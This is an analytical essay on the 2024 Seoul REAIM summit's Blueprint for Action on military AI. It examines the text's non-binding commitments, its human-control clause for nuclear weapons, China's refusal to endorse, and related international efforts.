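# The 2024 Seoul Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and Its Blueprint for Action

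## From The Hague in 2023 to the Seoul meeting of September 2024

The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. REAIM is a series of international meetings, started by the Netherlands and South Korea in 2023, where governments discuss with companies, researchers and campaigners how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Seoul meeting ended with the Blueprint for Action, a 20-paragraph text that 61 states endorsed. China did not endorse it, although it had endorsed the much vaguer text of the first summit.

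### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI tends to centre on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have many other uses for AI. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, by Afina (2024), a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists those that governments and experts raised in talks before the Seoul summit, including intelligence and surveillance, target recognition, cyber operations, electronic warfare, training and simulation, and predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail). In a Dutch government statement, Kajsa Ollongren, the defence minister in 2023, said she expected AI to simplify logistics too.

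Decision-support systems are the hardest case. They analyse data and recommend actions, such as targets, to a human who decides. Because a person still orders the strike, the systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even where the software has largely shaped the choice of whom to hit. Before the Seoul meeting, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots pointed to reports that Israel had used a system to suggest human targets in Gaza, and that the United States had used such systems to identify military objects in Iraq and Syria.

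No UN body had a mandate to deal with all this. In 2016 states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. By 2019 the group had produced eleven guiding principles, none of them legally binding. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* explained. Progress was slow. The Dutch foreign minister Stef Blok reported in October 2020, in a letter that appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2020), that the experts agreed on the importance of some human involvement but not on a definition of it. (The Tweede Kamer is the lower house of the Dutch parliament, and it files ministers' letters on REAIM under that title,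 "International Security Strategy".)

Unlike the Geneva group, REAIM covered AI across military operations, and its texts needed support only from the states that chose to endorse them. The Dutch ministers took care not to present it as a rival. In July 2022, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), they described its scope as the use of force and the steps and decisions leading up to it, including decision support. They also said they did not intend to settle anything about autonomous weapons outside the convention.

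### A Dutch motion and the summit in The Hague

The idea for the summit came out of a Dutch parliamentary debate on 24 April 2019 about the United States and Russia abandoning the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, a motion introduced that day, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) called on the government to push for a treaty or other binding rules on "new potential weapons of mass destruction", but did not mention AI. The house adopted the motion on 14 May with one party against, according to the Tweede Kamer's voting record, *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag* (2019). DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) instead traced the summit to a 2021 motion for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the parliamentary record shows a different year and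 subject.

Successive ministers took four years to move from binding rules on weapons of mass destruction to a voluntary dialogue on AI. In 2020 Blok thought existing international law was sufficient for the time being. A year later Ben Knapen, by then the foreign minister, told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021) that the government would carry out the motion through a conference focused on military AI. He wanted companies to take part because most AI development happens in the civilian sector, and countries beyond the usual allies because wider support would make any agreement more effective. He also had an industrial motive, writing of keeping a technological edge and of a level playing field for Dutch firms.

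By mid-2022 Dutch officials were in talks with 17 countries about a possible political outcome. In January 2023 the ministers reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) that South Korea had become co-host after the Dutch approached it, but they did not explain the choice. The Korean government's own interest is easier to document, because it has since presented REAIM and the civilian AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 as part of a bid to lead in setting international rules for AI.

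The first summit took place at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The ministers' report that June, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), put attendance at about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, with 80 government delegations, while the Oslo peace research institute PRIO gave 2,500. The open programme had more than 45 breakout sessions, on subjects including drone swarms, gender bias and AI in nuclear command and control. Just Security reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned at the summit whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses at all.

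Government representatives met behind closed doors on the second day. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend either, and Israel took part but did not sign the final statement, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). India, Brazil and South Africa also attended but did not endorse the statement.

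That statement, the Call to Action, was a short, general text in favour of more dialogue, shared knowledge and national strategies. Both the United States and China endorsed it. The Dutch ministers called them the two most important players in the field and counted their endorsement as proof that a worldwide dialogue had begun. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, the countries on the list "underline the need" to put responsible AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives to that end. A state could agree to that without changing anything its armed forces were doing. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* noted that China was already recommending that the work go through the UN.

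The best count of the call to action's endorsers is 57, the number of names on the list that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published. The list includes Palestine, which may be why its title refers to "Countries and Territories". Just Security also reported 57 and the Dutch ministers said "more than 50", but DutchNews.nl reported 60 and Reuters "more than 60 countries". The higher figure may have come from attendance, since a caption with the Reuters report applies "more than 60 countries" to the representatives posing for a group photograph. The list could also have changed after the summit, as the ministers still called it the "current" list in June 2023.

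### The American declaration and the regional consultations

At the summit that produced the Call to Action, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, launched a competing text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described as "non-legally binding". Neither text mentioned the other. The US declaration gave more practical detail, with 12 guidelines at its launch and ten measures by the time other governments joined that November. According to an account on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, the measures include making military AI systems auditable, giving them well-defined uses, testing them rigorously throughout their life, and having senior officials review high-consequence applications.

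On 13 November 2023 the State Department announced that 45 foreign governments had joined its initiative, up from 31, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post noted that China was absent. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That month the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a plenary meeting, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. Austria was to be one of the chairs, although it had not joined the Call to Action.

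By the spring of 2024, the two texts had drawn support from similar numbers of states, and the conspicuous difference between their supporters was China. The declaration was also Washington's document, although *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, by Steene and Jenks, presented it as the "beginning of a process" (Steene had helped to develop it). The Reuters correspondent Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the hosts in Seoul wanted a discussion that no single nation dominated.

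To prepare for it, the Dutch and Korean governments held five regional consultations in the first half of 2024, with local partners for all but the online one. Afina, who attended them all, gives these places and dates:

| Region | Place | Date in 2024 | Regional co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore | 27 February | Singapore |
| South East Europe, Middle East, South Caucasus, Central Asia | Istanbul | 23 May | Türkiye |
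| Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi | 6 June | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

*REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), published by RSIS, the Singapore think tank that helped to organise the Asian meeting, dates the meeting to 26 and 27 February. The extra day was almost certainly for the forecasting exercise that preceded each of the four in-person consultations. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, used these exercises to take officials through specific situations, such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad or making military decisions under tension and time pressure. The Santiago meeting also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because governments in the region saw these as their main security problems.

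Afina found agreement across regions on complying with international law, on the human element as the key to accountability, and on the need for training and expertise. Governments disagreed about how to regulate, which risks to prioritise and what the process should lead to. Many wanted to move from principles to practical implementation, and wanted an explanation of how the parallel forums fitted together. Her brief is the fullest public account of the consultations, but it is not disinterested, because the Netherlands and South Korea help fund the UNIDIR programme that produced it.

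### Seoul, 9 and 10 September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second summit, under the motto "Responsible AI for a Safer Tomorrow". The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, although Kenya does not appear on the 2023 list of endorsers. The Korean foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to the Korea Herald report *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (Daum News, 2024). Diplomats call the format "1.5-track" because officials, who would meet alone in "track 1" talks, share the event with companies, academics and international organisations.

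The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) describes three plenary sessions at the summit. The first covered what AI means for international peace and security, including the course of conflicts and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In the second, participants looked for ways to turn general principles for responsible use into concrete action, and in the third they discussed future governance. There were also 47 breakout sessions and two special sessions in which technical experts and people from industry explained AI to policymakers.

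Meanwhile, Korean companies were exhibiting military AI in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel. The ministry said openly that they used the exhibition to promote their products to foreign visitors. This followed from Knapen's original reasoning that the makers of this technology need to take part in discussions about its rules, though campaigners could easily criticize a meeting about restraint that was also a sales opportunity.

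On the second day, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired a ministerial roundtable with representatives of more than 90 states. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, cited the lack of human judgement and a lower threshold for violence as dangers, but added that an army may also suffer badly if it does not use an AI system. Cho presented the Blueprint for Action at the closing session that followed.

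There is little public information about who wrote the Blueprint. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) credited the "combined wisdom" of governments, academia, industry and civil society but named no drafters. The Dutch said the 2023 text grew out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions. The hosts in Seoul may well have developed the Blueprint the same way, drawing on the regional consultations, but neither Cho nor the ministry described the negotiations.

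States joined the Blueprint one by one, and it did not need everyone's consent. Under a Geneva-style consensus rule, any one of the 96 governments could have blocked it. At the summit, Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, announced his country's endorsement and urged the others present to follow (Singapore Ministry of Defence, *Dr Ng*, 2024), so a finished text must already have been in circulation. Lee reports in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* that when the organisers announced the Blueprint, it was not yet clear how many of the governments supported it.

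A state that endorses the Blueprint declares political support for it but takes on no new legal obligation. International humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of war, binds states whether or not they endorse. Some sources obscure the Blueprint's non-binding status by using the language of treaties. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) does so in its headline, though the article says that the agreement is not legally binding. Dutch ministers also wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025) that 61 countries had "signed", two sentences before calling the Blueprint a non-binding outcome document.

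For some governments, endorsing the Blueprint changed little at home. Ng said Singapore could support it because it matched the country's existing national and defence policies. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, defended the Blueprint's limited demands. He called it an incremental step and told Lee that moving "too fast, too soon" would carry a very high risk of many countries refusing to engage.

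## What the Blueprint for Action says

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has a short preamble and 20 numbered paragraphs. The paragraphs are divided into three parts, which match the summit's plenary sessions: the effects of AI on peace and security (paragraphs 1 to 6), implementation (7 to 12) and future governance (13 to 20). The document covers uses of AI from logistics and training to command and control, over the whole life of a system.

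### The three parts

The endorsing states affirm that military AI should not undermine international peace. They say AI may make operations more precise and so help protect civilians, and may support peacekeeping and the monitoring of arms control agreements (paragraph 2). They also list risks, including design flaws, biased data, malicious use, arms races and a lower threshold for conflict (paragraph 3).

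Paragraph 4 names five "high impact" uses that could deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The list puts software that advises on combat in the same category as weapons, unlike the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. But being on the list does not subject a use to any extra test or safeguard.

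Paragraph 5 covers weapons of mass destruction and includes a clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 6, the states call for controls to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", whom they do not identify. They add that these controls should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes.

The part on implementation opens with compliance with international law (7) and the importance of national strategies, policies and, "as appropriate", legislation (8). Paragraph 9 then sets out six principles, which the states describe as not exhaustive:

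- (a) AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- (b) Military uses of AI must comply with applicable national and international law.
- (c) Humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of AI, and this responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".
- (d) AI needs to be reliable and trustworthy, with appropriate safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those that come from bias.
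- (e) "Appropriate human involvement" needs to continue through development, deployment and use, with measures to keep the use of force under human judgement and control.
- (f) The people who work with a system need to understand its outputs well enough to explain, trace and trust them.

The word "appropriate" in (e) matters because it is acceptable both to governments that want a person to approve every strike and to those that want a person only to set a mission's limits beforehand. The Geneva experts had not managed to define human involvement either, and the Seoul text did not resolve that disagreement.

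After the principles, the Blueprint lists many possible measures, such as testing and oversight (10), and encourages legal reviews and confidence-building (11). It also states that responsible AI does not hamper research and innovation (12).

The last part is mostly about how to continue the discussions. The states favour an open discussion that allows for different security concerns (paragraph 14), help for developing countries to take part (15 and 16), more talks on data (17) and a "flexible, balanced, and realistic" approach (18). Paragraph 19 lists other forums, including the Geneva group and the US-led Political Declaration. Paragraph 20 describes responsible military AI as "a task of generations", but the text sets no date and names no host for another summit.

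### What the states commit to

The 20 paragraphs open with nine different verbs. "Recognize" is the most common, with five, followed by "stress" with four. The states "commit" to something in only three:

- to further discussions and dialogue on developing measures for responsible AI (10);
- to stronger international cooperation on capacity-building (16);
- to continued global and regional dialogue (20).

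Paragraph 10 commits states to discuss developing rigorous testing and evaluation, continuous monitoring, robust national oversight, and clear accountability frameworks. These are the most demanding terms in the document, so the paragraph is easy to misread as a commitment to put such measures in place. A state could meet the commitment by joining the discussions, even if it tested nothing.

Even these three commitments follow a preamble in which the states "invite all stakeholders" to do what is listed, so read literally, the states are inviting themselves to commit. This is probably a drafting quirk, meant to let companies and universities associate themselves with the same text, and I would not read much into it.

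The word "must" appears twice, in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), both times about complying with law that binds states anyway.

The Blueprint defines no terms, not even AI or human involvement, and prohibits no weapon or practice. It has no deadlines, no duty to report on progress and no means of checking compliance. It uses the word "verification" only for arms control agreements and the technical checking of AI systems. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Blueprint a "declarative document" that lays out a roadmap. Cho acknowledged in his closing speech that measures for implementing it had yet to be developed.

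### Changes since the Call to Action

The Call to Action by REAIM (2023) has 25 points and covers many of the same topics. The table compares the main points of the two texts, with point or paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | States will work to ensure that humans remain responsible (6) | Humans remain responsible, and machines can never take this over (9c) |
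| Human oversight | Safeguards and oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacities (12) | Appropriate involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force (9e) |
| Law | International law in general (preamble, 17) | UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law by name (7) |
| Risk assessment | Need to assess risks by type of application and military context (7) | A general mention in the preamble, and a list of risks (3) |
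| Timing of adoption | Late adoption may bring a disadvantage, premature adoption inadvertent harm (8) | No equivalent |
| Data | Governance mechanisms should exist from the early design phase (10) | Need for further discussions on governance mechanisms (17) |
| Personnel | Should understand a system's characteristics and limits, with training on relying on it (13) | Should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust its outputs (9f) |
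| National rules | Invitation to develop frameworks, strategies and principles (19) | Importance of these and, as appropriate, legislation (8) |
| Capacity-building | Invitation to states (18) | Commitment to cooperate (16) |
| Research and industry | Separate appeals to academia and companies (21 to 24) | Invitation to join exchanges and other efforts (11) |
| Global dialogue | Commitment to continue it (17) | Commitment to continue it (20) |
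| Legal reviews and confidence-building | No equivalent | Encouraged (11) |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No equivalent | Need to prevent AI from helping them spread (5) |

Most of the changes from the 2023 Call to Action make the text firmer or more specific. The Blueprint for Action states a categorical rule on responsibility, whereas the Call to Action only promised to make an effort. The Blueprint also names international humanitarian law, which the Call to Action did not, and turns an invitation on capacity-building into a commitment. The commitment to dialogue was already in the Call to Action.

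A few changes weaken the 2023 text. In 2023 the endorsers agreed that data governance mechanisms "should be established", but in Seoul they agreed only to discuss them. The Blueprint also omits the earlier warning that armed forces might adopt AI before testing it enough, and the reminder that human overseers have limited time and capacity. I have found no public explanation for these omissions.

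Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the process was now "getting more towards action". He said, for example, that the text laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make, conditions such as human control, and how to take confidence-building measures. The text does contain a condition of human control, though it is open to broad interpretation. It also mentions confidence-building measures but doesn't explain how to carry them out.

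The text does not support Brekelmans's claim about risk assessments. The preamble says only that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", and no paragraph sets out a type of assessment, who should make it or when. At most, paragraphs 3 and 4 would give an assessor a list of dangers and uses to start from. Point 7 of the Call to Action was more direct. The Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) published after the third summit, was the first of the three texts to recommend considering legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment.

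### An example: buying a system that recommends targets

Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint names decision-support systems for combat, so it covers software that combines satellite images, phone signals and social media posts to recommend buildings to strike. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation.

The army would first have to decide whether to hold a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), it is unclear how far this duty extends to decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, thinks the duty covers systems that influence how armed forces use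 their weapons.

The states in Seoul could have endorsed that reading, but in paragraph 11 they only encouraged "the development of effective legal review procedures". The army could therefore endorse the Blueprint and still buy the software without a review. The Conversation's *Global powers are grappling with responsible use of military AI* (2024) overstates the Blueprint by counting "universal legal reviews" among its tangible steps.

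Under 9(d), the system needs safeguards against malfunction and bias, but the army may choose them, and there is no maximum error rate. The annex to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes 16 recommendations on decision-support systems, calls for tests that simulate enemy deception and a realistic civilian presence, and for new tests whenever the software or its purpose changes. These tests matter because an enemy adapts once the fighting starts, and the training data may stop resembling the battlefield.

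The officer's decision is the hardest part. People under pressure tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. The ICRC warns that an officer may end up as a "human rubber stamp". If our officer approves each target after thirty seconds, a human is involved, and the army can call that involvement appropriate. Principle 9(f) helps somewhat, because the officer should be able to explain the recommendation, but the Blueprint sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require the officer to consult other sources. The ICRC recommends that users check each output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and that armed forces consider deliberately slowing down at certain points.

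Blanchard and Bruun describe reports about Gospel, a system that Israel has used in Gaza. According to these reports, a human formally authorises each strike, but the process is geared towards rapid cycles of recommendations, with little to slow it down before an attack. Israel has not endorsed the Blueprint. If it had, I doubt that anyone could have shown from the text alone that this process violated it.

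If a strike kills civilians because the software mistook a family's house for a command post, the army cannot blame the machine under 9(c). This is the clearest thing the Blueprint rules out. The Blueprint does not settle whether the officer, the commander who set the pace, the developers or the officials who bought the system must answer for the mistake. Nor does it require the army to keep a log, investigate or suspend the software, although the officer's ability to "trace" outputs would be of little use without records. The 2026 text added audit trails.

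International humanitarian law applies throughout, so the people planning the attack must judge whether the house is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, whatever the software recommends. The Blueprint mainly adds questions that a parliament or a journalist could put to a government that endorsed it. These questions are somewhat useful, but a government could answer most of them in very general terms.

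### Whether the text is too weak

In *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considered the Blueprint an important step in building norms and highlighted its passages on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data. But the Blueprint had no implementation guidance, institutions or funding, and he argued that it could not advance the governance of military AI without resources.

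Harjani proposed modest remedies. Each of the five co-hosts could lead a working group on one issue. Endorsing states could pay to expand the work of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body the Netherlands had set up after the first summit. Regional organisations could decide what was practical for their members, and governments might prefer funding work in their own region to paying for a global structure they had less influence over. He also pointed out that few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, so a promise to do so would mean little without help.

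Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR had already defended the Blueprint in Seoul, warning that going too fast would drive many countries away. His warning has some support. About 30 governments sent representatives to the summit but did not endorse the text, even though Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, called its principles the "lowest common denominator" in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024). Fewer governments might well have endorsed a stricter text.

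Still, I think the warning is a stronger argument against binding rules than against Harjani's proposal. Working groups funded by willing states would not oblige other states to do anything. Technical detail also doesn't seem to deter many governments. The Political Declaration goes into more detail on design, testing and safeguards against failure, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The comparison is limited, though, because the declaration is also non-binding and had strong US diplomatic support.

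Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) have since acknowledged this gap, writing in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that specifics on how regulation of military AI will work in practice are "consistently missing from the picture". They were describing the whole field, not only REAIM.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws instead of guidelines, objecting that neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint contained binding rules or even advised that new legal safeguards were necessary. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urged an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until new legal safeguards exist. Under that moratorium, the army in the example could not use its new software to choose targets.

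Persi Paoli's objection is strong here, because a moratorium most needs the states that use these systems, and they are the least likely to join. Waiting also has downsides. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the ICRC, remarked that companies just outside the doors in Seoul were "actively selling the very systems" under discussion.

In an article for the Carnegie Council, Rosen argues from the experience of drone warfare that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may restrain armed forces more effectively than law. But those are instructions to particular people about particular operations. The Blueprint contains nothing that specific, so governments would have to write their own.

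## The nuclear weapons clause and China's refusal to endorse

The last clause of paragraph 5 of the REAIM Blueprint for Action concerns the use of existing nuclear weapons. The endorsing states consider it particularly important that people stay involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using these weapons.

### Wording from three nuclear powers

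The formula predates REAIM. The United States, the United Kingdom and France used it in an August 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the US government then included the same language in the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023. It had removed the language by November because talks with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The formula reappeared in the Blueprint ten months later.

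In the 2022 working paper, three governments with nuclear weapons made a promise about their own conduct, while the endorsers in Seoul, most of whom have no nuclear weapons, only called human control crucial. The working paper also covered procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. The Blueprint has no equivalent, although a leader with only minutes to decide may have to accept whatever the warning system reports.

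Su and colleagues, citing the summit's official list of supporters, name four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the blueprint: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. That leaves out China, India, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

### What the words cover

"Informing" covers what leaders learn before they decide, such as satellite and radar warnings, intelligence and advice. "Executing" covers what happens afterward, from sending the order to launching the missile. If the clause covered only the decision itself, a president could comply by personally ordering a strike based on a report that nobody had checked.

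The word "critical" narrows the clause further. The Blueprint doesn't list critical actions, so each state decides which ones count. Predicting when a missile part will fail presumably doesn't count. Sorting routine satellite images might not either, unless one shows crews fuelling missiles.

The phrase "sovereign decisions" leaves each state to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and probably how to make that decision. Su and colleagues point out that nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorise use and how much they disclose about their chains of command, which makes a common standard of human control hard to define.

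The clause ends with the qualification that it is "without prejudice to" the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This was probably meant to reassure states that want to abolish the weapons and worry that rules for controlling them imply accepting them. It was a small concession for the nuclear powers, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States say they share that goal anyway.

### Why the clause is not a ban

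Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, inform leaders and transmit nuclear orders. Suppose a state trains a model to tell missile launches from other heat sources in satellite data, and the model reports an attack. An officer compares the report with radar readings and passes it up the chain of command. A second AI system then ranks the possible responses for the president, who chooses one.

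The clause permits both systems, because people take part in each critical step. It would conflict with a system that detected an attack and launched missiles by itself. It would arguably also conflict with one that sent warnings straight to the president without anyone checking them, since the clause also requires human involvement in "informing" the decision.

As with the targeting software, it is unclear how much the officer has to do, and a glance at the screen might count as involvement. Automation bias is a danger here too, because an officer who believes a false alarm could set off a nuclear response. Su and colleagues warn that operators may also make the opposite mistake and trust an AI system too little.

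AFP's headline about an "agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons" was only partly right. Leaving a launch decision to AI would go against the clause, but states could still use AI extensively in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, takes its definition of "human in the loop" from a 2012 US Defense Department policy. A person is in the loop if the weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise targets. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. These definitions suit a drone better than a warning system, which doesn't select targets. The association found no agreed limits on how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

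### SIPRI's case for going further

Su and colleagues think governments have concentrated too much on keeping a human in the loop. They argue that nobody has defined the human's role, and they also point to dangers outside nuclear systems. AI could guide conventional long-range missiles more precisely and help track an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers. A state that fears losing its launchers has a reason to use them early in a crisis. The danger could therefore grow even if both sides kept people in charge of every nuclear decision.

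They suggest that states work out how much human control they need, and set red lines for how much AI, and what kinds, they allow in nuclear and related systems. They think general promises to obey humanitarian law would add little here, because it is hard to imagine a lawful use of nuclear weapons.

The point about conventional weapons is convincing, and redrafting paragraph 5 would not address it. But red lines would be difficult to check, because governments keep their nuclear systems secret, NPT obligations limit technical cooperation on weapons, and inspectors used to looking for physical evidence would have trouble with software. Su and colleagues mention the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, as a possible model. It brings together 30 countries, with and without nuclear weapons, to work on verification despite limits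 on what they can tell each other.

The narrow principle's one advantage is that governments are willing to state it. The Arms Control Association lists statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. India, which did not endorse the Blueprint, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Russia wrote in its report for the 2026 NPT review conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. In its report for the same conference, the US promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, and did not use the word "critical".

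### What China did and said in Seoul

The diplomat Ma Shengkun led China's delegation to the summit, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). CISS (2024), a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that it had brought Chinese experts to several breakout sessions at the invitation of South Korea's foreign ministry.

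The Chinese government's public account is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). The day after the summit ended, a reporter from the Chinese channel Dragon TV noted that China had attended and asked for details. Mao said that the delegation had explained China's principles for governing AI:

- a prudent and responsible attitude;
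- developing AI for good;
- a people-centred approach;
- agile governance;
- multilateralism.

She added that these principles were well recognised by other parties, and that China would remain "open and constructive". She didn't mention the Blueprint or explain why China had not endorsed it, and nobody at the press conference asked her to.

China probably did not object to the Blueprint's general principles. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Su and colleagues summarise, the Chinese government had already called for mechanisms to ensure human responsibility, training for operators and efforts to stop the technology from spreading. All of these have counterparts in the Blueprint.

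### Possible reasons for the refusal

China gave no official reason for its refusal, so any explanation is an inference. The nuclear clause is an obvious candidate because the 2023 text, which China endorsed, contained nothing on nuclear weapons. In May 2024, the United States had also publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Endorsing the Blueprint would have given the United States much of what it had asked for.

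But two months after Seoul, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry included this point in its published account of the meeting. Xi evidently had no objection to the basic principle.

The Lima statement doesn't entirely rule out the clause as a reason for China's refusal, however. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform and execute that decision. China may have been unwilling to go that far. It may also have preferred to settle the matter directly with the American president than endorse a sentence written by three other nuclear powers.

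China's preference for the United Nations is better documented. In 2023 China was already recommending that work on military AI go through the UN, and Mao's list of principles included multilateralism. But China had the same preference when it endorsed the Call to Action. The preference may have mattered more in 2024 because the Blueprint was more specific, and so looked more like norms that states had developed outside the UN.

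Russia's exclusion explains very little. The organisers had kept Russia out of the first summit as well, and China endorsed that summit's text regardless.

Rivalry with Washington fits the timing of China's refusal somewhat better. Unlike the Call to Action, the Blueprint acknowledges the Political Declaration, which China had not joined. Chinese officials could also have read paragraph 6, on keeping harmful AI from "irresponsible actors", as support for American export controls. That reading is less persuasive because the paragraph also protects access to AI for non-military purposes, and China had itself warned about proliferation in its 2021 paper.

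China most likely declined to endorse the Blueprint both because it asked more of China than the Call to Action had and because its wording on nuclear weapons came from the United States and two of its allies. China also did not endorse the text from the 2026 summit in A Coruña, where its delegation presented its own idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

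### The General Assembly's resolution of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. In it, states demanded human control and oversight of these systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they put this into practice.

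The resolution goes further than the Blueprint in some respects. Its demand covers the systems as a whole, without the word "critical", and the nuclear powers would have to explain themselves in public. But the resolution doesn't ban AI in NC3 either, since the demand expressly includes systems that already "integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also isn't binding, despite the word "demands".

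The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

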